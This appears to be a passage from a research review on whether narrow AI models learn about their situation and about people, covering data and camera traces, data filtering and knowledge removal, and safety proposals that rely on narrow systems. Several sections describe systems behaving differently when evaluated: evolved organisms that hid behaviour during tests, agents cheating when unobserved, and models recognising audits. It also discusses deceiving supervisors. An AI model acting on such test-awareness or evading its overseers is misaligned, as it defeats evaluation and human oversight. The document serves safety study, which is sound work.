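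Content still seems to help distinguish the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of their activations in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The groups matched the collections for 47% of the images. The matching images mostly showed people and indoor scenes for CC, products and logos for DataComp, and outdoor scenes for YFCC. The researchers take the low figure as a sign that the collections differ little in content, since the same method recovered the ten categories of a standard set of object photos with 82% accuracy. But grouping by similarity detects only the most prominent differences, and a linear classifier trained on the same activations identified the collection 67% of the time.

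Either kind of difference would change a model's input when it moves from training to use. A developer can remove one kind more easily than the other. Processing all images in the same way would reduce the traces of resizing, but it wouldn't change whether they show products or landscapes.

### Traces of cameras and compression

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested how much 47 image encoders retain about the way a photo was made. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Eleven had learned only to classify images, and twelve from images without labels. The other 24, including OpenAI's CLIP, had learned to match images with text, which gives them much broader information than images alone.

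The researchers compressed each image at one of six settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's output. With the best image-text encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It also exceeded 80% for three levels of sharpening and three degrees of resizing. People often can't see these changes. Many encoders trained only to classify images also retained traces of these changes well, especially those with a design called ConvNeXt. Encoders trained without labels generally retained the least.

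Cameras leave traces too, but a classifier might identify a camera from what people tend to photograph with it. So Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each photo and had the classifier use the remaining border to name which of nine companies made the camera. It was right more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. With some of the image classifiers, it was right less than 20% of the time. In a later revision of the study, the researchers gave every encoder the same part of each photo, so differences in cropping can't explain these results.

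These traces can distort judgements of content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to find its partner among others. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photo. An otherwise almost perfect encoder could fall below 85%, because it treated photos from similar cameras as similar. The researchers made this test deliberately hard. When they assigned compression settings to images at random, the encoders classified the content only slightly less accurately than when all images had the same setting.

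Image-text encoders may retain more because of how their training images are prepared, rather than because captions mention cameras or picture quality. Developers who train encoders without labels usually distort the colours and sharpness of the images so that the network learns to ignore such changes. When Ramos and colleagues trained an image-text encoder with these distortions, traces of processing became much harder to decode. Traces of the camera also weakened, though less consistently. Distortions can't be the whole explanation, since an image-text encoder called SigLIP retains relatively little about compression although its developers didn't use them.

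The study compared the encoders with guessing rather than with untrained networks, so it doesn't show how much of the retention is due to training. But the experiment with distorted images shows that a developer's choice of training method can greatly reduce what a network retains.

### How weak evidence adds up

Evidence that is almost worthless in one image can become strong over many. Suppose that a certain camera trace appears in 50% of a model's training images and 60% of the images it receives in use. An image with the trace multiplies the odds that the model is in use by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. An image without it multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On average, an image from real use therefore provides this much evidence:

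0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.02 nats

A nat is a unit of evidence like the bit but about 1.44 times as large, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If the odds start out even, one image typically moves the probability of being in use from 50% to about 55% or 44%. But evidence from independent images adds up:

500 × 0.02 = 10 nats

This multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, so an ideal observer would now put them at about 22,000 to 1. The total varies by chance, and about one time in six the odds would still be below 300 to 1, though 300 to 1 is also strong evidence.

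However, the images have to be independent. If 500 X-rays come from the same scanner, they all carry its trace for the same reason, so the trace counts as roughly one piece of evidence.

The model also has to combine the evidence. An ordinary image classifier can't combine evidence from different images, because its weights are fixed and its activations for one image don't affect the next. At 0.02 nats per image, 500 images provide 10 nats in total, but the classifier only ever has 0.02 nats available at once. Karvonen's chess network likewise carries nothing over from one game to the next.

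A model with memory could combine evidence from many inputs. The blind navigation agents had memory within each journey, and a language model can use everything in a long conversation. Training a model further after its release also gives it a kind of memory, because the new data changes its weights. But the model must also have learned to store the relevant evidence. The blind agents' memory retained little about detours that didn't matter for reaching the goal.

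### Why training doesn't directly reward detecting use

Training changes a network's weights according to its errors on training inputs. Take a network whose output has two parts:

output = g(x) + d · h(x)

Here x is the image, g(x) is the ordinary diagnosis, d is a detector that equals 1 in real use and 0 in training, and h(x) is a change in the diagnosis that takes effect only in use. Because d is 0 for every training image, h(x) doesn't affect the training error, and nothing in that error shapes it. A network without the detector would have the same training error. In the coin example, if all the training coins came from factory A, learning to tell the factories apart would not help a program.

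A detector can still form as a by-product. A network that uses the make of scanner as a shortcut has some part that identifies the scanner. At a new hospital, that part may take a value it never took in training. Training didn't determine what the network should do then, so its diagnoses may change in ways nobody intended.

Training can, however, directly favour detecting tests if it includes both tests and ordinary operation, with different consequences for each. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) mentions an example from artificial evolution. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and to resume it afterwards, because organisms that behaved differently in the two situations had an advantage.

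These programs did not need the concept of an evaluation. Similarly, if a game shows a camera icon whenever the developer penalises cheating, an agent can learn to cheat only when the icon is absent. To do this, it needs to connect the icon with the penalty, which is an ordinary fact about the game.

### What situational awareness adds

Ngo and colleagues emphasise that a situationally aware model must recognise which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its context. This skill comes in degrees, and researchers can test it by observing behaviour, without settling whether the model is conscious. At the high end, a model could use knowledge of several kinds:

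- how people will respond to its behaviour, including what its supervisors want and what would displease them
- that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, and how people probably trained it
- what its user interface is like, and how people might deploy copies of it.

An experiment with GPT-4, a general language model, illustrates how a model can link differences in its input to the idea of training. Ngo and colleagues gave it news articles and asked whether each could have been part of its training data. It classified all of them correctly, and it could still pick out articles from after its training when the researchers removed all explicit dates. To do this, it had to infer roughly when an article was written and compare that with when its own training data ended, which takes more than separating older articles from newer ones.

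In *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra argues that training pushes general models towards knowledge of their own situation. Their training is part of the world, and understanding it helps them predict what inputs they will receive and what people will reward. Developers also want models to be able to explain, for example, that they have no information about events after a certain year. Cotra adds that a short plain-text input gives a model few clues about its situation, but developers will tend to supply more information because it makes models more useful.

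Little of this argument applies to a network trained on X-rays or chess games. Its data doesn't describe neural networks, developers or releases, and a concept of training wouldn't improve its predictions. Public code, however, includes many programs that train and test neural networks, so a model trained only on such code might learn a good deal about how these networks work.

The studies of image collections and cameras didn't test for the link. Researchers could test for it with two unrelated signs of real use, such as an unfamiliar scanner and a date after the end of training. They could teach a model to respond to one sign, then check whether it responds the same way to the other without further teaching. A model with an idea of being in use should respond to both, while one that had only learned to detect the scanner would not respond to the date.

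General language models do recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. Recognition doesn't always affect behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that mentioning a benchmark cut one model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7% in one environment, but *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found no significant change in performance when an agent was told that it was being evaluated.

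A model can have one kind of self-knowledge without another. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that the latest language models can name their family, such as Claude, but not their version.

Cotra also questions whether the end of training matters most to a situationally aware model. Developers can retrain a system after they release it, so such a model might attend more to how much control people still have over it. A trace of a new scanner contains hardly any information about that control.

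### Circuits that worked only during measurement

A system's behaviour can depend on a test even if nothing in the system represents the test. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. A program connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of electronic switches. It scored each circuit, then combined and altered the best designs to produce new ones. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

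Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and those signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a high score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The circuits amplified radio signals from their surroundings, but nothing in them represented a computer or a laboratory. Amplification isn't a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, because the output could be read directly from the input. Evolution selected circuits that scored well in that room, where radio signals happened to be available.

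In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to measure them. The oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground, and in a simulation the circuit also worked when Layzell replaced the oscilloscope with a simple resistance. An observer could mistake this dependence for a system recognising a test and behaving well only while the test lasts. Other circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

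A difference in behaviour between testing and use is therefore weak evidence that a system has recognised the test. The oscilloscope circuits also show what happens when training never includes real use. If the oscilloscope was connected whenever the program scored a circuit, a design that needed it scored the same as one that didn't.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how a simulated system can interact with its surroundings. Most narrow models are programs that receive input in a fixed format, so they have far fewer ways than a bare circuit to pick up unplanned influences from their surroundings. But software also has unintended channels. Ngo and colleagues note that some agents trained by reward have learned to exploit bugs in their training environments.

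## Experiments that withhold or remove knowledge

The networks described so far lacked knowledge of some subjects because their data didn't cover them or because their training gave them no reason to learn them. Developers can also try to create such gaps on purpose, by leaving a subject out of a model's data or by removing what the model has learned about it. Many experiments of this kind use language models with broad knowledge and a single gap, which makes them almost the reverse of narrow models. But they test an assumption that also matters for narrow models, that a model won't know about a subject its developers leave out.

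### Filtering a topic out of the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to learn general biology but not facts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a short final phase. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Even when the classifier reviewed everything, filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

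The test questions came from a public benchmark of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they left out the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

| Test | No filtering | Strictest filtering | Guessing |
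|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld topic, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Withheld topic, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered model did no better than guessing. With the options shown, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some answers. Its average score for general abilities fell by only half a point, which may be chance, since that average rose in the three other filtered versions.

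Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medicine from the training data of smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, so a cheese recipe could stay in the data without its sentence about infections. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well as unfiltered models on subjects far from medicine.

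A linear probe on the filtered models' activations separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as a probe on the unfiltered model, but the probes had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly distinguish tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not, which a model could do without having learned medicine.

Filters also miss some material, and a model can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford recall that people could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early language model, even though it was trained on English documents that contained only occasional fragments of French.

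### What the remaining data implies

Even a perfect filter removes only the documents or tokens about a subject, and other data may imply the same facts. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this on narrow models in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must end the attack at once. Marosi and Antal trained networks only on games in which nobody gave check.

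To test what these networks had learned, Marosi and Antal collected 18,701 pairs of positions with a king in check. In each pair, the pieces' ordinary movement allows the same two moves on both boards, but one is legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A network passes if it prefers the legal move on both boards. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs, and a network that ignored the board would pass none. The smallest network passed 65% and the largest 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for networks trained on ordinary games.

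This knowledge likely comes from the rest of the game. Even when nobody is in check, players can't move their king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving another piece. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal kept replies to check in the networks' input but did not train the networks to predict them. When they also stopped training the networks to predict moves in positions where a careless move would expose the king, their estimate of how much the networks learned about check from the rest of the data fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions lowered the estimate by 19% or 33%.

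However, one of the networks that received no signal from replies to check had not learned that a player in check must respond, even though it had information about which squares were dangerous. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for an ordinary network.

Other skills can hardly be learned from the remaining data. In a common text notation for molecules, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A network that received no training signal for these digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004.

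In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained narrow models on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins, and used them to rank mutations by their effect. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between their rankings of viral mutations and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 with the viral data. It rose by 0.071 without it, so the filtered models gained about 36% as much from other proteins alone. Filtering made almost no difference for non-viral proteins.

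The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on labelled examples could still extract information about those viruses from the model's activations.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. The chess result fits this, because a rule that shapes almost every game is hard to withhold by removing the games where it is most visible.

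### Supplying the information later

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions about the withheld topic, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when they received the summary along with the question, so they could still understand text about the topic.

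When retrained, the filtered models relearned the topic slowly, over as many as 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens. They resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge developers had tried to suppress after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the suppressed knowledge but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the facts, while the others had kept them in some form. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the slow relearning, because the arrangement of a model's weights also affects how fast it relearns.

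This is slow only in a relative sense, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the models had trained on. A model usually relearns a withheld subject much faster than a new network would learn it. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for replies to check, their most advanced chess networks needed less than 1% of the tokens needed by a network starting from random weights. The figure was 3.1% to 7.5% when it included some preparatory steps without the restored signal. The molecule network raised the probability of the correct digit from 0.0004 to 0.36 in two training steps.

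To test whether these networks simply learn anything quickly, Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct replies to check, producing a false rule that takes a new network as long to learn as the true one. The chess networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. Much of their advantage was therefore specific to real chess, and they had already learned most of what the missing skill depends on.

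After modest retraining, the protein models also regained what they had lost. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training data to catch up, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount.

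Developers can also make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text but used some of it once every 50 training steps to make the model's predictions of medical text worse. At 1 billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Its predictions of general text hardly worsened, though it lost somewhat more knowledge of biology than with filtering alone. Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of how little a model knows, because it also depends on whether training has made the subject harder to learn.

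### Naming a city from its distances

Filtering can also fail when many documents each contain a harmless hint. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned the general model GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about five cities, each given a made-up name. One statement might give the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The known cities in these statements were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the renamed one, and no statement gave its country.

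When asked what City 50337 was, the model named the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. When choosing between a typical food of the city's country and those of neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. The researchers gave it no examples in the question and did not let it reason in writing, so it must have combined the statements during training.

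The hints were enough because the model had already learned geography. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one. A second distance leaves two possible points, and a third usually rules out one of them. This method requires the locations of the other cities. Answering a question about food also required the knowledge that the city at the resulting point is Paris and that Paris is in France.

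A narrow model trained from scratch on the same statements would have none of this knowledge. If its data gave the distances between enough pairs of cities, it could in principle learn their relative positions, as a network trained on taxi directions can learn something about streets. But its data would not connect those positions with a country, a language or a dish.

In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of single coin tosses, and the models could then give some indication of the coin's bias in words. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin did, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. A narrow model trained on the same tosses could also learn the bias, but it could not report it in words.

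The general models were unreliable at this too. They did poorly when the hidden fact was an unnamed mixture of two mathematical functions. Their training data, unlike real data, also consisted almost entirely of relevant hints. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they were both given, so the much stronger models of 2026 may need fewer or weaker hints. The more a model already knows, the more it can infer from a hint, which matters for proposals such as training a system only on science and mathematics.

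### Skills that need simpler skills first

A developer who wants a narrow system may also find that narrow data isn't enough to teach the task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed this with an artificial problem about parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even. The network receives a string of 64 bits, plus a few control bits that indicate the task. Each of four simple tasks asks for the parity of its own four bits. The compound task asks for the parity of all sixteen:

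y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) mod 2

Here x₁ to x₁₆ are the sixteen relevant bits, and the network has to learn which of the 64 they are. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64. Neural networks learn by small improvements, but a partly correct choice of bits is no better than a guess, because the parity of fifteen of the right bits gives no information about the parity of all sixteen.

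Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the compound task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the compound one. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits, so the bits that matter for a simple task are far easier to find. A network that has learned all four simple tasks can combine their answers, which reduces the compound task to the parity of four numbers.

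Networks with two layers of internal units learned the compound task much faster than networks with one, which is consistent with the first layer solving the simple tasks and the second combining them. But this can't be the full explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with one layer also learned the compound task with the help of the simple tasks.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The broader data in their experiment was still about strings of bits. Similarly, a developer whose chess network can't learn a difficult skill might be able to add simpler chess exercises without adding anything about people or the outside world. The experiment shows that the right training data can be broader than the task, but not how much broader it must be for any real task.

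### Why skills are hard to cut out

A developer could instead train a broad network and remove everything the task doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own units. To test whether it does, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep only one. They scored each unit by how much removing it changed the network's error on the task they wanted to keep:

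score = |error without the unit − error with the unit|

The researchers then removed the units with the lowest scores first. Even after they had removed as many units as they could while preserving the wanted task, a little retraining often partly restored performance on the unwanted task. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the network's random initial weights.

Ordinary training has no reason to keep skills apart, because a network earns the same score whether its units specialise or not. A network may also need to represent more features than it has units, so that each unit takes part in several. Michaud and colleagues therefore trained the network further on the wanted task with an extra penalty:

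total = error + λ · Σ √(sum of the squares of one unit's weights)

The sum covers all units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit adds nothing to the total only if all its weights are zero, so training shuts down units that the wanted task doesn't need. After this training, the unwanted skill no longer came back.

Michaud and colleagues removed units from Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining, removing units at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python, and they found no distinct set of "Python" units to keep. They didn't test what the reduced models still knew about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had lost any of this knowledge.

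Developers can plan from the start of training to remove knowledge later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For articles labelled as safe to keep, they switched off the reserved part so that the rest of the network would learn to work without it. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

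This method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did at the same level of performance on other subjects. It has a particular advantage when labels are wrong. In a similar experiment with stories in English and Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the part of the network reserved for Spanish, whereas with a filter the entire network would have learned from that text. The Wikipedia model needed about 6% more computing to learn everything else. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, about the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over.

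### Products that start from general models

Michaud and colleagues got better results by cutting down an existing general model than by training a new one from scratch, with the final model size and the amount of Python text held fixed. This gives developers a practical reason not to train narrow models from scratch. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models for a particular domain are typically general models with further training, such as a cybersecurity model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, but they gave no figures.

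Biology is an exception. Developers still train many protein and genome models from scratch on sequences, and in 2026 Maiwald and colleagues classed these models separately from general language models. They are much smaller than the leading general systems, so training them from scratch is more affordable. Practice varies in medical imaging. Some pathology models are trained only on tissue images, while the X-ray models that Yang and colleagues studied were first trained on everyday photographs.

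A product's task therefore doesn't show what knowledge its model contains. A program that only suggests chess moves may run on a general model that had learned about people and how AI systems are tested before it was trained for chess. The chess training is unlikely to have erased that knowledge. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities and rarely changes them.

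## Safety arguments that rely on a narrow system's ignorance

A theorem prover that has no information about people can't tell its supervisors what they want to hear, because nothing in it represents a supervisor. Several proposals for safe AI rely on reasoning of this kind. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

1. If a developer trains a model on data that isn't about people, the model will have no information about people.
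2. A model without information about people can't deceive them or plan against them.
3. A model that can't deceive people or plan against them is safe, even if it is far better than any person at its task.

Few researchers accept all three premises without qualification. Most claim only that the less a system knows about people, the safer it is, and they add other safeguards.

### Proposals that depend on narrowness

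Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a proposal called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspects its internals to check that it considers nothing outside this sandbox. Without detailed information about human behaviour, the model should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger doesn't treat this ignorance as enough for safety, because in the limit the best STEM AI would probably have goals that put it at odds with people. He hopes that the lack of models of human behaviour makes this easier to prevent in practice.

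Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons to be cautious about any advanced system that models people's preferences, judgements or thinking. One reason is that people have to check the system's work. In their example, a system designs a city's public transport. If it has no model of its reviewers, a design probably looks good to them because it is good. Otherwise, it may look good because the system has learned what they approve of.

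Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with a probability of

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90

If a second system has learned to make bad designs attractive, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, the probability falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60

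The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is now much less informative. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They add that the problem remains without human models, though they expect it to be weaker. Developers who reject every version whose flaws they notice and keep adjusting the rest gradually select for flaws they can't notice.

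Another reason is the risk from programming mistakes. If someone accidentally reversed the sign of a system's objective, the result would probably be worse if the system represents what people want than if it solves puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant also point out that a good psychological model would help a system find loopholes in its supervision or hide what it is doing. They don't present their arguments as decisive, and mainly want more research on systems that work without human models.

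Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* relies on limiting what AI systems do rather than what they know. Drexler describes a future in which many separate AI services each carry out a bounded task with bounded resources, so that no single agent pursues long-term goals of its own. He even argues that broad knowledge of the world can help a service do its task safely. Evidence that narrow models learn about people therefore does little to weaken this proposal.

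Some policy proposals also separate narrow from general AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on building systems that outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that building them is safe and the public strongly supports it. A system that excels only at designing proteins would fall outside the ban. In *Keep the Future Human*, also from 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the strictest rules for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and urges developers to build controllable tools instead. These proposals don't depend on narrow systems being ignorant of people, but they do require a way to decide which systems are narrow and a reason to think that those systems need less control.

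### Three kinds of training data without text about people

The first premise is false if it means no information at all, because Karvonen's chess network learned to estimate players' strength from lists of moves. How much a model can learn this way depends on who or what produced the data and on what the training rewards.

Chess games between people contain the most, including evidence of the players' strength and of the threats they tend to overlook.

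The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, took three days to become better at Go than any person, without any information about human games or strategy. People chose the rules and the size of the board, but the program had no reason to learn anything about those people beyond the rules. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

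Machine-checked mathematics falls between the two. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof, and Mathlib is a large library of mathematics that people have written for it. Mathlib's files typically begin with their authors' names and contain comments in English, though the theorems aren't about people. The theorems' names, such as "exists_infinite_primes", are abbreviated English. A developer could delete the comments and replace the names with numbers, but the remaining text would still reflect which theorems people find interesting, how they like to divide up a proof, and how long a proof they are willing to write.

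Whether a model learns any of this depends on its training objective. Suppose one contributor usually finishes routine steps with a single automatic command, while another writes them out. A network trained to predict the next line of a human proof will do better if it can infer which of them wrote it, just as the forecaster in the coin example does better by inferring the factory. A network rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof doesn't get this benefit, because a valid proof earns the same reward in any style.

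| Training data | Traces of people | Do the traces help in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Human chess games | Strength, habits, typical oversights | Yes, they help predict moves |
| Games against itself | The choice of rules and board | No, apart from the rules |
| Human proofs, predicted line by line | Names, comments, style, choice of theorems | Yes, they help predict the text |
| Human theorems, with a reward for valid proofs | Choice and wording of theorems | Only slightly, by showing which theorems are likely |

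The last row is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. They note that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. The traces are much stronger in engineering, where the usual height of a door handle reflects the height of people and a transport plan depends on when they go to work. A developer who removed everything about people from a collection of science and engineering problems would also have to deal with medicine, ergonomics and much of biology. A model can also infer part of a missing subject from what is left, as the chess networks that never trained on a king in check showed.

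Deceiving a supervisor takes much more knowledge than this. A system would have to represent that someone reads its output, what that person can check, and what the person will do next. A network that has learned which threats weak chess players overlook could use that knowledge to set traps on the board, but not to get a bad transport plan approved. Once the developer has removed comments and similar material, learning about supervisors would do little to help a model in training on any of the three kinds of data. So a weaker version of the premise is plausible, namely that a model trained without text or images of people will probably learn little about them that is useful outside its task.

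### What an inspection of the model could establish

A developer would prefer to check that a model considers nothing outside its sandbox rather than assume it, and STEM AI includes such a check. But this is hard to establish, because it is a claim about everything the model might represent on every input it might receive.

A probe may find nothing because it tests for the information in the wrong form, as happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT. Probing for a system's model of humans is also difficult because suitable training examples may not exist. To train a probe for a system's estimate of its supervisor's patience, for example, researchers need inputs labeled as coming from patient or impatient supervisors. If the system's training data contains no supervisors, it contains no such inputs, and any that researchers invent may be unlike anything the model has learned to process.

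Testing more inputs helps only up to a point. If a perfect detector finds no sign of human modelling on n randomly chosen inputs, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

If a test of 3,000 inputs finds no sign that a system models people, the system could still do so on 1 in 1,000 inputs, or up to 1,000 times in a million uses. Real detectors also miss cases, and inputs during use may differ from those in the test.

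A positive probe result can be equally misleading, as the tests for patients' race in disease detectors showed. A probe might identify a theorem's author from a prover's activations only because some authors write longer statements, and almost any network's activations would reflect length. Testing for many facts also produces more false alarms. Researchers who test for 1,000 facts about people, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about ten false alarms from a model that has none of this information.

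Comparisons with untrained networks would remove many of these alarms, and interventions could show whether the model uses the information that remains. Even if it does, the model isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a network that predicts human proofs may use information about an author's habits only to predict the next line.

Checking whether a model represents people at all still has some value. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that, among possible designs, a system that models people accurately is very close to one that manipulates them. If so, it would be very hard to inspect a system full of information about people and decide whether it uses that information honestly. A physics system that suddenly represents its operators' beliefs should be easier to notice. The check would be easiest if a normal system contained no information about people. But training on human data leaves some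 in the model, so the developer has to decide how much is normal, and an abnormal amount becomes harder to detect.

### Misleading people without a model of them

The second premise is more plausible, because a system can't plan around supervisors that it doesn't represent. However, it can still mislead them by accident. If a bug makes a proof checker accept an invalid step, training that rewards accepted proofs will favour that step, and mathematicians who trust the checker will believe false theorems, even though the prover doesn't represent mathematicians at all. The evolved circuits similarly amplified radio signals from a laboratory that they didn't represent.

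A system can also learn deliberate deception from opponents that aren't human. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. It had developed its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, without any records of human games, and it bluffed. To learn this, it needed only a game in which the other players couldn't see its cards and misleading them helped it win. Pluribus could deceive only by betting, and its task didn't require it to represent its developers. But a developer who wants to prevent deception can't look only for human data, because games with hidden information and rival players can teach some of the same skills.

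A system may also learn about people after its training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models could answer questions about the withheld topic when the prompt explained it. A science system that takes requests from researchers will receive their questions, corrections and complaints, which contain information about those researchers. The system can accumulate this information only if it keeps notes or continues to train.

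Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that research on the scale of curing cancer, which would take many people years, requires a system that can accumulate information. An AI that carried out such a project would have to learn facts and skills that were not in its training. They also consider an assistant that does four hours' worth of work at a time. If the developer erases its memory after each task, it spends the next task catching up, but if it keeps its memory, it can plan over longer periods and build up skills that nobody intended it to have. On this view, a developer probably can't keep a system ignorant and also have it do large research projects.

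This objection is strongest for work that involves laboratories, suppliers and colleagues. A long proof can also build on earlier results, but the system could store those results as mathematics, and its growing memory would contain no more about people than its training data did.

### Models that create other models

Hubinger raises a different objection to the sandbox. A model that considers only scientific problems might, in solving one, create a second model that considers other things. Suppose a developer asks a STEM AI for a better method of finding patterns in measurements, and it designs a new learning program. The STEM AI has considered only mathematics, but once an engineer runs the program on hospital records, the resulting network learns about patients, doctors and whatever else helps it predict the data. Inspecting the STEM AI would not reveal what this network has learned.

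The same could happen inside the model. Training might produce a network that itself learns or searches while it works on a problem, and guarantees about training need not hold for that inner learning or search. Hubinger notes that this difficulty affects every proposal for controlling what a trained model pursues, but is especially troublesome here.

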